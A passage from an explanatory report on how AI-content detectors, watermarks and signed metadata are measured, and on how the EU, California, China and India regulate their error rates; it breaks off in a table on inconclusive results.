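# Accuracy requirements for AI-content detectors and provenance tools in law and regulation

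## How detectors and provenance tools work and how their errors are counted

People often fail to tell AI-generated text, images, audio and video apart from human work. Several kinds of software try to identify such content, and lawmakers have begun to require that it be identifiable. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Like most current laws, the article specifies no error rate. Anyone who wants to set one, or to judge a tool without one, needs to know what these tools compute and how their errors are counted.

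A forensic detector examines the content itself and does not need a mark added beforehand. A provenance tool checks for a watermark that a company hid in the content or signed metadata that it attached to the file.

### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector checks an image, a recording or a passage of text for traces that AI generation tends to leave. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, lists the traces that developers use. Some are visible or audible, such as shadows that do not match the lighting or speech without breath sounds. Others have to be measured, such as the balance of fine and coarse detail in an image, the noise pattern of a camera sensor, or how predictable each word of a text is. Developers usually train a program on many items labelled as AI-made or not, adjusting it until its output separates the two groups.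 That output is a score, often read as the probability that the item is AI-made. The tool reports a positive when the score passes the decision threshold, a cutoff that the tool's operator can change.

Detectors work best on content that resembles their training examples, including output from the same generators, so a new generator can quickly make an old detector less reliable. Short texts give a detector little to measure. Human work can also contain the traces that detectors look for. NIST notes that text detectors wrongly flag English more often when the writer is not a native speaker. That error is hard to contest because the writer has only a score to point to, not a mark or record.

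### Watermarks and their decoders

Watermarking takes two programs. An encoder puts a hidden signal into the content, and a matching decoder tests for it.

Text offers the clearest arithmetic. A language model writes one word (strictly one token, a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of likely candidates. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains the widely used red/green scheme. Before each word, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the system nudges the model towards green. A reader notices nothing. The decoder uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green words. If the lists are equal in size, unmarked text should land on green about half the time, and the score measures how far the count exceeds that half:

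z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

T is the number of words and G the number of green words. In Puccetti's example, an unmarked passage has 51 green words out of 91 and scores 1.15. A watermarked passage has 72 out of 100 and scores 4.4. The decision threshold is 4.0, so the decoder flags only the watermarked passage. Roughly five in a million unmarked passages would score 4.4 or more by chance.

Companies now use refinements of this idea. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version in which the key replaces the random number that would otherwise decide between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The key has no effect where only one word fits, as after "2 + 2 =". Short or factual passages therefore carry a weak signal, and a watermark decoder's typical error is failing to detect watermarked text.

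For image watermarks, the encoder and decoder are usually neural networks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, whose encoder changes pixels too slightly for people to see. Its decoder computes a score, and after training the engineers set the decision threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate.

A watermark decoder can find only the signal that its own encoder embedded. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that in the week after OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2, when SynthID marks had only just begun to appear, OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of 200 AI-generated images and in none of 200 other images. False positives can still occur by chance or through forgery, since attackers have imitated several watermarks and placed them on content from elsewhere. Even a correct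 positive gives limited information. Anthropic's decoder can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed statement about a file's origin, attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which calls its records Content Credentials. The software that creates an image records, for instance, which model made it and when, computes a short fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the content nor the record has changed since signing. A certificate from an authority that vouches for identities ties the key to a named signer.

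A provenance check returns a category without a score, so there is no decision threshold to adjust. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four categories: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. According to *ValidationState*, a docs.rs reference page for C2PA's software library, a valid record is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks, while a trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to a trusted source.

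Provenance checks often miss AI-generated content because many platforms strip metadata from uploads and screenshots discard it. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to treat "not detected" as missing evidence, never as proof that a person made the content. False positives are rarer. C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials establish only whether the recorded information is well formed and untampered, not whether it is true. A careless signer or a stolen key can therefore cause a false positive by producing a wrong record that passes every check.

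### Four outcomes and two rates

Each item a tool checks has one of four outcomes. A true positive is AI-made content that the tool flags, and a false negative is AI-made content that it misses. A false positive is content not made by AI that the tool flags, and a true negative is such content that it does not flag.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports figures that make a convenient example. In OpenAI's tests on psychology text, its decoder found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (around 150 words), at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose someone checks 1,000 passages of that length, of which 100 are watermarked AI text and 900 are the work of people:

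| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Not AI-made | 9 false positives | 891 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of human passages that the tool wrongly flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-made passages that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate, or 80%. Each of these rates uses only one row of the table, so none depends on the mix of AI and human text. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, does depend on the mix.

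### Moving the decision threshold

An operator can lower either error rate by moving the decision threshold, but doing so raises the other. The red/green scheme shows how large this tradeoff is. Suppose a passage has 100 words, and each word is independently green with probability 70% if the passage is watermarked and 50% if it is not. The binomial distribution then gives the following results.

- If the decoder flags passages with 70 or more green words, it wrongly flags about 4 unmarked passages in 100,000 and catches 55% of the watermarked ones.
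- At 65 or more, it wrongly flags about 0.2% and catches 88%.
- At 62 or more, it wrongly flags about 1% and catches 97%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a tool's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. A tool that does no better than guessing produces a diagonal line, because it flags AI-made content no more often than other content. A good tool's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where false positives are rare. The area under the curve (AUROC or AUC) summarizes the curve as a number between 0 and 1. NIST describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen item of other origin, which is 0.5 for guessing.

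AUROC is useful for comparing tools before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99, yet it would be useless to an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand. Gowal and colleagues criticize AUROC for the same reason, since they are interested in false positive rates far below 1%. Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a stated false positive rate. Puccetti finds that 1% is the most common choice for text, and adds that a service with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million.

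A detector's actual false positive rate can exceed its target. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, used 100 unmarked images to set thresholds at a nominal 1% false positive rate. On 500 fresh images, five of the seven methods wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 3.4%. One percent of 100 images is a single image, so each of those five thresholds depended on the one or two highest scores in the sample.

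Gowal and colleagues recommend a more careful procedure. The operator takes n images known to be unmarked and counts how many, k, score at least as high as the image in question. The chance that an unmarked image would score so high is then at most (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), provided the new image resembles those in the set. If 4 of 999 score as high, this limit is 0.5%. The operator can use a second set, of watermarked images, to limit the chance that a watermarked image would score so low. If the score would not be unusual in either set, the tool can return an inconclusive result. This lets the operator limit both error rates at once, but leaves some images undecided.

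Operators can also require two tools to agree. In the *Abductive Corroboration* tests, on 4,000 images and three forensic detectors, this cut the number of false positives per true positive from 0.22 to 0.02. Some of this gain may reflect the usual trade-off between false positives and misses, since requiring agreement also increases misses. The paper does not establish whether one detector with a stricter threshold would do as well.

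### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Vendors and laws often use the word "accuracy", which in its technical sense means the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly. *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, a workshop report from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, calls it the most intuitive measure. In the table above, accuracy is (80 + 891) ÷ 1,000, or 97.1%.

Accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of the checked content that really is AI-made. On 500 AI-made and 500 human passages, the same tool, with the same two error rates, is 89.5% accurate. On 1,000 passages of which only 10 are AI-made, it catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so its accuracy rises to 98.8%. A tool that never flags anything would score 99% on those 1,000 passages, because it would be right about all 990 human ones.

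On that last mix, the useless tool is more accurate than the working one. With these error rates, the working tool is more accurate only when more than about 1.2% of the content is AI-made. A vendor can raise an accuracy figure by choosing the test mix, without changing the software, so a law that requires "99% accuracy" without specifying the mix sets a very weak standard.

### Choosing which error to limit

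A limit on one error rate alone is just as easy to satisfy, because a tool that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero and a tool that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero. A workable requirement has to limit both rates at the same decision threshold. Which limit should be tighter depends on how the result is used. If a university uses it to accuse a student of cheating, a false positive does more harm than a false negative. If a platform uses it to add a small label to synthetic images, regulators may accept more wrong labels in exchange for fewer misses. This choice can't be made on technical grounds, and if the law doesn't specify it, whoever sets the threshold decides.

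A statutory limit is the highest error rate that a law, code or standard allows. A decision threshold is a setting inside one tool, and a score of 4.0 in one tool has no meaning in another. Suppose the red/green decoder described above had to comply with a statute that capped the false positive rate at 1%. Flagging text at 62 green words would break the law, because the exact false positive rate is 1.05%. The operator would have to raise the threshold to 63, which would lower the false positive rate to 0.6% and the detection rate from 97% to about 95%. An update to the decoder might require a new threshold, but the statutory limit would stay the same.

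Signed metadata has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who had to reduce its misses could do so only by changing how files are handled, for example by persuading platforms to stop removing the metadata.

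## What current laws and codes say about accuracy

The European Union, California, China and India all have rules in force on marking or detecting AI-generated content, but none has set a statutory limit on errors. The rules use terms such as "reliable" and "extraordinarily difficult to remove", which companies have to translate into decision thresholds and test results. The EU and California require companies whose systems generate the content to offer a detection tool. China and India also require online platforms to judge whether their users' uploads are AI-generated.

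### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning organisations that place a generative AI system on the EU market, or put it into service, under their own name. Its first sentence requires them to mark the system's audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to ensure that this output is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". In guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) treats marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that embeds a watermark but offers no way to read it does not comply. People who may come across the content must have access to a means of detection that gives them a result they can read.

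The second sentence of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. It does not use the word "accurate". Providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs of implementation, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect.

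The Commission's guidelines define the four adjectives. Accuracy comes in mainly through two of them:

- Reliability is the ability to tell the output of the provider's system apart from other content accurately in "nominal conditions", that is, when nobody has altered it.
- Robustness is the same ability after ordinary alterations or deliberate attacks.

Effectiveness is broader and covers whether the solution detects its own marks and so helps people recognise the system's output. Interoperability means that marking and detection work across different companies' systems. It matters for accuracy because a person with a suspicious image rarely knows which company's decoder to try, and a mark goes undetected if nobody uses the right one.

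None of these definitions sets a minimum accuracy, but the guidelines do explain the limits on the duty. Technical feasibility is judged objectively, so a small company cannot plead its own lack of resources, but no provider has to use a technique that is still undeveloped or not yet on the market. The state of the art is what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research, and providers must keep adapting as it advances. The required accuracy can therefore rise without any change to the law, and an error rate that was acceptable in August 2026 might not be acceptable two years later.

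The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market. The guidelines came slightly later. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines apply only on formal adoption, once all language versions exist. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the official download page, describes them as adopted and has offered the translations since at least its 5 November update.

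### The Code of Practice and its quality measures

The AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted one with the Commission's support, and it was published on 10 June 2026, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Code is voluntary, but signatories accept every measure worded with "will". They must usually mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark. Signatories must also offer a detection mechanism for each type of marking.

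The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) has one measure for each adjective in Article 50(2). The first three bear most directly on accuracy.

Measure 3.1, on effectiveness, requires that marking and detection together enable people to distinguish the system's output from other content. The test is whether people can access and understand the detection results. The Code states that no quantitative metric applies and calls for a "user-based assessment". Signatories may, but need not, run panel studies of how well people understand the results. A tool with many false positives could pass this measure as long as its users understood its results, so any control on error rates has to come from the next two measures.

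Measure 3.2 requires signatories to achieve "a high level of reliability", as far as technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The assessment covers how accurately the tool detects the marking in unaltered content, and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Signatories choose "relevant metrics" for their type of marking, such as the error rate, and must demonstrate "low error rates" on a variety of samples. The samples must include content with the provider's own marking and other content, possibly from other companies' AI systems. As far as possible, they must exclude data used to train the AI system.

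The requirement to report results by text length is useful because an average taken mostly over long documents would hide a watermark's weakness on short ones. But the Code does not define "low", so a provider could use the word for a false positive rate of 1%, or for the rate below one in a million that Puccetti suggests for busy services.

The Code is also loose about which metric to use. Its glossary explains "error rate" as the probability that the detection mechanism misclassifies some content as AI-generated or manipulated. Read literally, that covers false positives but not misses. The glossary also says providers can break error rates down further, and gives the false positive rate as an example.

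**Measure 3.3, robustness.** The solutions must "maintain intended performance levels" under common alterations and adversarial attacks, again as far as is technically feasible. The provider decides what performance it intends. For ordinary alterations the Code lists three groups:

- changes that leave the content in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots or swapped words;
- changes that shift its parts, such as cropping, rotation, altered playing speed, paraphrase, or translation into another language and back;
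- passage through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen.

Detection must also survive local edits, for instance when a user blurs faces for privacy before submitting a photo.

Signatories "will ensure" that their solutions are robust to typical processing, but for attacks they will ensure only that robustness "is assessed". They choose which attacks to consider, provided that these are plausible for the type of content, the type of mark and the way the content spreads. They measure resilience by whether the tool can verify that a mark is intact or that somebody has tampered with it to misrepresent the content's origin.

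That measurement suits forged or altered marks better than deleted ones. When an attacker removes a watermark, the decoder has nothing left to verify, and the image looks like any unmarked image. The Code partly covers this by requiring the same metrics as for reliability. An error rate on attacked content would reflect removals if it included missed marks, but a provider following the glossary's definition could report a false positive rate, which removal attacks barely affect.

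### Judging the layers together

The Code applies these requirements "holistically across all marking techniques employed rather than for each technique individually". The Commission interprets Article 50(2) the same way in its guidelines. A provider therefore does not have to show that each technique meets the requirements on its own.

In an invented example, signed metadata survives on 40% of the copies of a company's images that people check, and it never causes a false positive. The company's watermark decoder catches 90% of the marked copies and wrongly flags 1% of other images. The tool reports a positive if either layer does, and the two layers fail independently. The combined miss rate is then 60% × 10%, or 6%, and the combined false positive rate is 1%. The metadata alone misses 60% of the copies and would fail almost any reliability test, but under the holistic rule the company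 can report the combined miss rate of 6%.

The combined figure depends heavily on how many copies keep their metadata. Screenshots keep none, so the same tool would miss 10% of a test set made up entirely of screenshots. The Code does not set what share of the test copies should have metadata, so the provider's choice of test content largely determines the result.

Under an either-or rule, each added layer reduces misses but increases false positives. Suppose the company adds a forensic detector, which is optional under the Code, that catches half of the remaining misses and wrongly flags 2% of other images. The miss rate falls to 3%, but the false positive rate rises to about 3% because each image has two independent chances of being wrongly flagged. The Code lets the provider choose how to combine layers, and commits signatories to strive for the "best possible balance" between the four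 qualities.

### Measure 4.2 and the provider's own benchmarks

Signatories must test their marking and detection before they place a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions representative of real use. Under the Code, recognised test methods are expected to emerge eventually, in particular ones that the Commission's AI Office endorses after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. Until then, Measure 4.2 lets signatories test and report "according to internal benchmarks and industry best practices". Using independent experts is optional. A company that builds on another firm's model may rely on that firm's test results but remains responsible for compliance.

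For now, the company that needs a low error rate also chooses the test content, the metric and what counts as low. Even an honest in-house test can make a tool look more accurate than it is if the sample is too small, as in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*. Two providers' internal figures can't be compared if one tested on long documents and the other on short messages.

Outside checks happen after the fact. On a reasoned request, signatories must give the authorities their compliance documentation and access to their marking and detection tools. The documentation may lack detail, since the Code requires only a high-level description of how the provider has implemented each measure. Access to the tools matters more, because an authority can then run its own samples through them. Signatories must also follow up on substantiated shortcomings that outsiders report.

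### Metrics that the drafts named and the final Code dropped

The experts published two drafts before the final version. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* appeared in December 2025, and their *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) followed on 5 March. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* presented the second draft as a loosening of the rules. Neither draft proposed a maximum error rate, but both were more specific than the final text about which errors to measure.

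| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics for reliability | False positive, false negative and bit error rates | The same three | "Relevant metrics", such as the error rate |
| Content to compare with AI output | Human work | Unmarked human work | Any other content, possibly including other AI systems' output |
| Metric for attacks | None named | Attack success rate, plus the reliability metrics | The reliability metrics |
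| What has to be reliable | The solutions, without further detail | Each marking with its detection | All layers together |
| Upkeep | Update detectors to keep false positives low | Re-evaluate decision thresholds periodically to keep false positives low | Correct substantiated shortcomings |
| What users learn | A confidence score | An indication of confidence, where feasible | Which technique produced the result |

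(The bit error rate is the share of a watermark's hidden message that the decoder reads wrongly.)

The most important loss is in the top row. Both drafts required signatories to demonstrate low false positive rates and low false negative rates, though without setting numbers. The final text replaced this with "low error rates", which may mean the same thing, and a cautious provider will report both rates anyway. But an authority that wanted the false negative rate would now have to argue for it from the general wording of the measure.

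Both drafts also gave some guidance on balancing the two types of error. Signatories were to keep false positive rates low "while preserving detectability", which suggests that the drafters saw false positives as the error to control first. The final Code drops that sentence, so providers can choose where to set the decision threshold. It also drops confidence scores, so users of a signatory's tool can learn that a result came from a watermark, but the provider does not have to disclose the decoder's confidence.

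Some changes improved the text. Testing against other companies' AI output is harder to pass than testing against human work alone if a decoder tends to confuse its own mark with other generators' traces. The final version also distinguishes more clearly than the first draft between accuracy on unaltered content and how accuracy varies with length and subject.

The first draft of the Code asked for views on setting thresholds for very short texts, which are difficult to mark. The final Code includes one number related to performance. It exempts texts below 200 tokens from watermarking, on the ground that current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" from that length. It does not define that level.

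### The Commission's assessment and its limits

The Commission and the AI Board have both assessed the Code as adequate. The law firm Morais Leitão dates the Commission's opinion to 8 July 2026 and the Board's assessment to 9 July. EU institutions have thus accepted the Code as a suitable way to show compliance, although it sets no maximum error rate.

Signing the Code does not establish that a particular tool is accurate enough. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, signing is not a safe harbour, and national authorities can still investigate what a signatory has built. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

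National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for a narrower group of systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Neither the Act nor the Code sets an accuracy figure, so an authority that wanted to fine a provider for poor accuracy would probably have to show that other providers, using accepted techniques on similar content, do noticeably better.

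### California's AI Transparency Act

The duties under California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) began on 2 August 2026. The act originally required large providers of generative AI to offer a free "AI detection tool". An amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and renamed this a "disclosure verification tool". It also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers smaller providers. CalMatters (2026) has the bill's text.

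The amended act covers images, video and audio but not text. The provider's tool must let users assess whether the provider's system created or altered a piece of content, apart from minor modifications. It must also output any system provenance data it finds, such as the type of system that produced the file. The provider must make the tool publicly accessible, with reasonable limits for security, and must let users call it from other software. Instead of building a tool, a provider may direct users to a third party's tool that meets the same conditions.

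The new name fits provenance tools better than the old one did. "AI detection tool" suggests software that can recognise AI content in general, which a decoder for one company's marks cannot do. It is less clear whether the change also lowers the accuracy requirement. If a platform strips the metadata from an AI-generated image and the watermark doesn't survive either, the tool will correctly report that it found no disclosure in the file, but the user still can't tell that the image came from the provider's system. The provider could argue that its tool verified everything there was to verify, and a prosecutor could reply that the act still requires a tool that lets the user assess the image's origin.

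Only one duty in the act concerns how well the tool works. A provider must collect user feedback on the tool's "efficacy" and incorporate relevant feedback "into any attempt to improve" it. The act does not require the provider to attempt improvements, measure error rates or publish them. Feedback is also likely to be skewed, because a photographer whose genuine picture the tool attributes to an AI system has good reason to complain, while someone deceived by an undetected fake may never find out.

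The act is stricter about the mark itself. To the extent technically feasible, providers must include a hidden mark, called a "latent disclosure", that provides, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with the provider's verification tool.

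This is in effect a robustness requirement, and its wording is stronger than the Code's. A screenshot discards signed metadata, so on a plain reading metadata alone would not be enough wherever a durable watermark is feasible. But California doesn't list any operations that a mark must survive, while the Code lists dozens that a mark should survive. California also doesn't specify who must find removal difficult, which matters because a specialist with a program written to erase a mark may succeed where an ordinary user with a photo editor can't.

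The word "accurate" appears in the act's opening findings but not in its requirements for the tool. Those findings describe provenance technology as still developing and call for adaptive legislation. No authority approves a tool before release. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for civil penalties, and a court would then have to decide what "extraordinarily difficult" means.

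### China's three grades of certainty

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Companies that generate content must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number. The Measures encourage them to add watermarks too. Platforms that distribute content have to check uploads and show the public one of three notices, depending on the evidence:

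- Where the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform states that it is.
- Where the platform finds no such metadata but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform states that it may be.
- Where there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected AI-generated.

The national standard records the same grades in the metadata as 1 (confirmed), 2 (possible) or 3 (suspected). The grades depend on the kind of evidence, not on a measured probability. A user's declaration ranks above a forensic detector's finding, regardless of the detector's confidence score.

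The third grade lets a platform act on a forensic detector's result without asserting that the result is correct. For this grade, the Measures don't limit the detector's error rate or specify how strong a trace must be. Because the duty to label depends on what the platform detects, a platform with a weak detector has fewer items to label. The internet information, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting authorities enforce the Measures.

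The standard sets precise requirements for other things. For example, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A regulator can check this by measuring the label and the image, but checking a detector's error rate takes a large set of files of known origin.

### India's duty to verify what users declare

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective on the 20th. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism. Before publishing an upload, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use appropriate technical measures to verify the accuracy of the answer, and label the content if either the answer or the check confirms that it is synthetic.

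The rules explicitly address the accuracy of the user's declaration, but they require only that the platform's own checks be appropriate, reasonable and proportionate. They set no error rate for the tools. An earlier draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped that figure from the final rules.

The either-or condition makes false positives harmful to users. If someone truthfully declares that a video is real but the platform's detector wrongly flags it as synthetic, the platform has to label it as synthetic. A Chinese platform in the same position would label it only as "suspected". An Indian platform that neglects the duty risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, so it has a reason to label a video wrongly rather than miss a fake.

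### Who must be accurate, and about what

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must get right | Standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), with the Code | Providers of generative AI | Telling their own system's output from other content, before and after alteration | Reliable and robust as far as technically feasible; "low error rates" under the Code | The provider's own tests, then national authorities or the AI Office |
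| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Whether their own system created or altered an image, video or recording | A tool that lets users assess this; a mark "extraordinarily difficult to remove", if feasible | Users through feedback; the attorney general and local government lawyers through lawsuits |
| China's labelling Measures and GB 45438-2025 | Generators and distributing platforms | Generators: the label in the metadata. Platforms: whether an upload is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | Type of evidence, with no error rate | Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities |
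| India's 2026 amendment | Creation services and large social media platforms | Services: labels and provenance data. Platforms: whether users' declarations are true | Technically feasible marking; appropriate and proportionate checks | Mainly courts, when a platform claims immunity |

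## Defining what counts as an error

Suppose a law limited false positives to 1% and misses to 5%. No current law contains these figures, but they are useful for testing definitions. The same tool could meet both limits or fail them, depending on which question it has to answer, how much AI editing makes content "altered", what counts as one item, how the law treats cases the tool declines to judge, and when signed metadata counts as wrong.

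### Whose AI the tool looks for

Under both California's act and the EU Code, detection tools check for content from the provider's own AI system. The EU Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, commits signatories to let people verify whether content "has been generated or manipulated by their AI system". California's act has a similar phrase, and the trade publication TechInformed called the resulting tool "narrower than a general detector". A newspaper editor with a suspicious photo usually wants to know whether any AI system made it, not just one provider's.

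An early OpenAI tool shows how far apart the answers to these two questions can be. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports tests of a forensic detector for images from DALL-E 3, the company's image model at the time. It caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images that no AI had made. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other AI models. Applied to 1,000 images of each kind, with 0.5% as the rate for non-AI images, those figures give three sets of results:

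| What the rule asks | False positive rate | Miss rate | Limits of 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did our system make this? (tested against non-AI images only) | 0.5% | 2% | Passes |
| Did our system make this? (tested against non-AI images and other models' images) | About 3–5% | 2% | Fails on false positives |
| Did any AI make this? | 0.5% | About 46–49% | Fails on misses |

Flagging another model's image counts as a false positive in the second row and a correct detection in the third. The test in the first row doesn't include such images. The Code allows either of the first two tests, because its comparison content only "possibly" includes other systems' output.

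Signed metadata needs the same care, since cameras and news organisations attach it too. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* notes that Content Credentials cover both AI and non-AI content, so a tool that treated every credential as a sign of AI would wrongly flag signed camera photographs.

### How much editing makes content "altered"

California's tool has to identify content that the provider's system "created or altered, except by minor modification". The bill text on CalMatters defines a minor modification as any of eight operations:

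- a change to brightness, contrast or color
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill, explains that the list of editing techniques keeps small AI edits from triggering the act's duties. The draft of 26 March also listed resampling, which the final act omits. The analysis quotes an advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which asked for more specific descriptions of the techniques "to avoid ambiguity".

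The ambiguity arises because the list names operations without limiting their effect. An AI system that turned a red flag blue in a news photograph would have made "a change to color", and a crop can remove the one person who gives a scene its meaning.

Under the act, using an AI system to crop a genuine photograph does not count as altering it. But a system that watermarks everything it outputs will mark the cropped photo, and a decoder that correctly detects the mark will then produce a false positive. A provider can avoid this only by having the system recognise minor edits and leave the results unmarked. If the system generated the photo in the first place, the photo still counts as AI-generated after cropping, so a decoder that no longer finds the mark has produced a false negative.

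The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warns that a person can feed a real image into an AI system and get it back unaltered except for a watermark. Whether a decoder is wrong to flag that image depends on what a positive result is supposed to show. According to its help page, OpenAI treats a signal as evidence that one of its tools processed the content, which would be true here. California's test is whether the system created or altered the content, so a positive result is wrong.

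Removing hiss from an interview recording is on the list of minor modifications. But a generative program might also rebuild syllables that the microphone barely caught, and so add words the speaker never said. Whether a flag on the recording is correct depends on whether this still counts as "denoising." The list's grammar is also unclear. If "in audio" applies to the whole phrase, denoising a photograph is not a minor modification.

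**A half-rewritten essay.** Unlike California's act, Article 50(2) covers text, but it exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Rewriting half an essay probably goes beyond this exemption, although an edit that kept every argument intact would be harder to classify. According to OpenAI's help page, its text watermark does not show how much the model contributed or whether it was editing a user's own writing.

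Where the law leaves the boundary open, the decoder's threshold and the length of the text determine it. For example, suppose the red/green decoder has a decision threshold of 4.0, and 70% of the words the model writes are green, compared with 50% of the student's own. An 800-word essay with 400 rewritten words has an expected 480 green words and a score of 5.7, so the decoder flags it. A 200-word answer with 100 rewritten words has an expected 120 green words and a score of 2.8, so the decoder does not flag it. For the expected score to reach the threshold, the model must have rewritten about 35% of the longer text but 71% of the shorter one, and nobody chose those shares. The Code allows but does not require providers to report what proportion of the content their system produced and where the changes are, which would help in such cases.

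California sets a different threshold for large online platforms. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces another amendment to the same act. From January 2027, the amendment requires these platforms to show whether provenance data identifies content as "generated or substantially altered" by AI. The act's definitions do not explain "substantially". If an AI tool erases a passer-by from the background of a photo, the provider's detection tool should report the edit, because erasing objects is not on the list of minor modifications, but the platform may not have to.

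### What counts as one item

A rule on error rates has to specify what the rate is a share of. Google reports the results of its watermark check on videos by segment and by track, for example "SynthID detected within the audio between 10-20 secs". This is more informative than a single result for the whole file, but it also gives the company several ways to count errors.

If a tool misses three seconds of AI-generated speech in an otherwise genuine 60-second interview, it has judged 95% of the recording correctly, but counted by file, it has missed the only AI-made item. False positive rates can also be much higher by file than by frame. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of frames, independently of each other, and the tool flags any video with at least one flagged frame. It will then wrongly flag 95% of genuine 10-second clips at 30 frames per second, since each has 300 frames. Neighbouring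 frames look alike, so real errors would cluster and the figure would be lower, but a 1% limit per frame is still far looser than a 1% limit per video. The Code refers only to "samples" and does not specify whether a video is one sample or many.

Error rates for text may be counted per passage, per document or per person. A student who hands in 20 pieces of work in a year, each with an independent 1% risk of a false flag, has an 18% chance of at least one. Errors may not be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a writer's style once will probably do so again. Epoch AI, a research group that tested text detectors in the versions available in June 2026, took five passages from each of 99 authors and cautioned that the human passages were therefore not fully independent. A false positive rate of 1% on such a set is about five wrong flags, which could fall on five different authors,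 about 5% of the people tested, or all on one. A university would want to know which, because in the second case one honest student faces repeated accusations while the published rate stays at 1%.

### Inconclusive results

A detector that may decline to answer can improve its published error rates without getting better at telling AI-made items from others. For example, a detector might judge 1,000 AI-made items and 1,000 others, and its operator might then let it return an inconclusive result on the 500 items whose scores are closest to the decision threshold, where most of the mistakes are.

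| | Answers every case | Declines 500 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made: caught | 900 | 730 |
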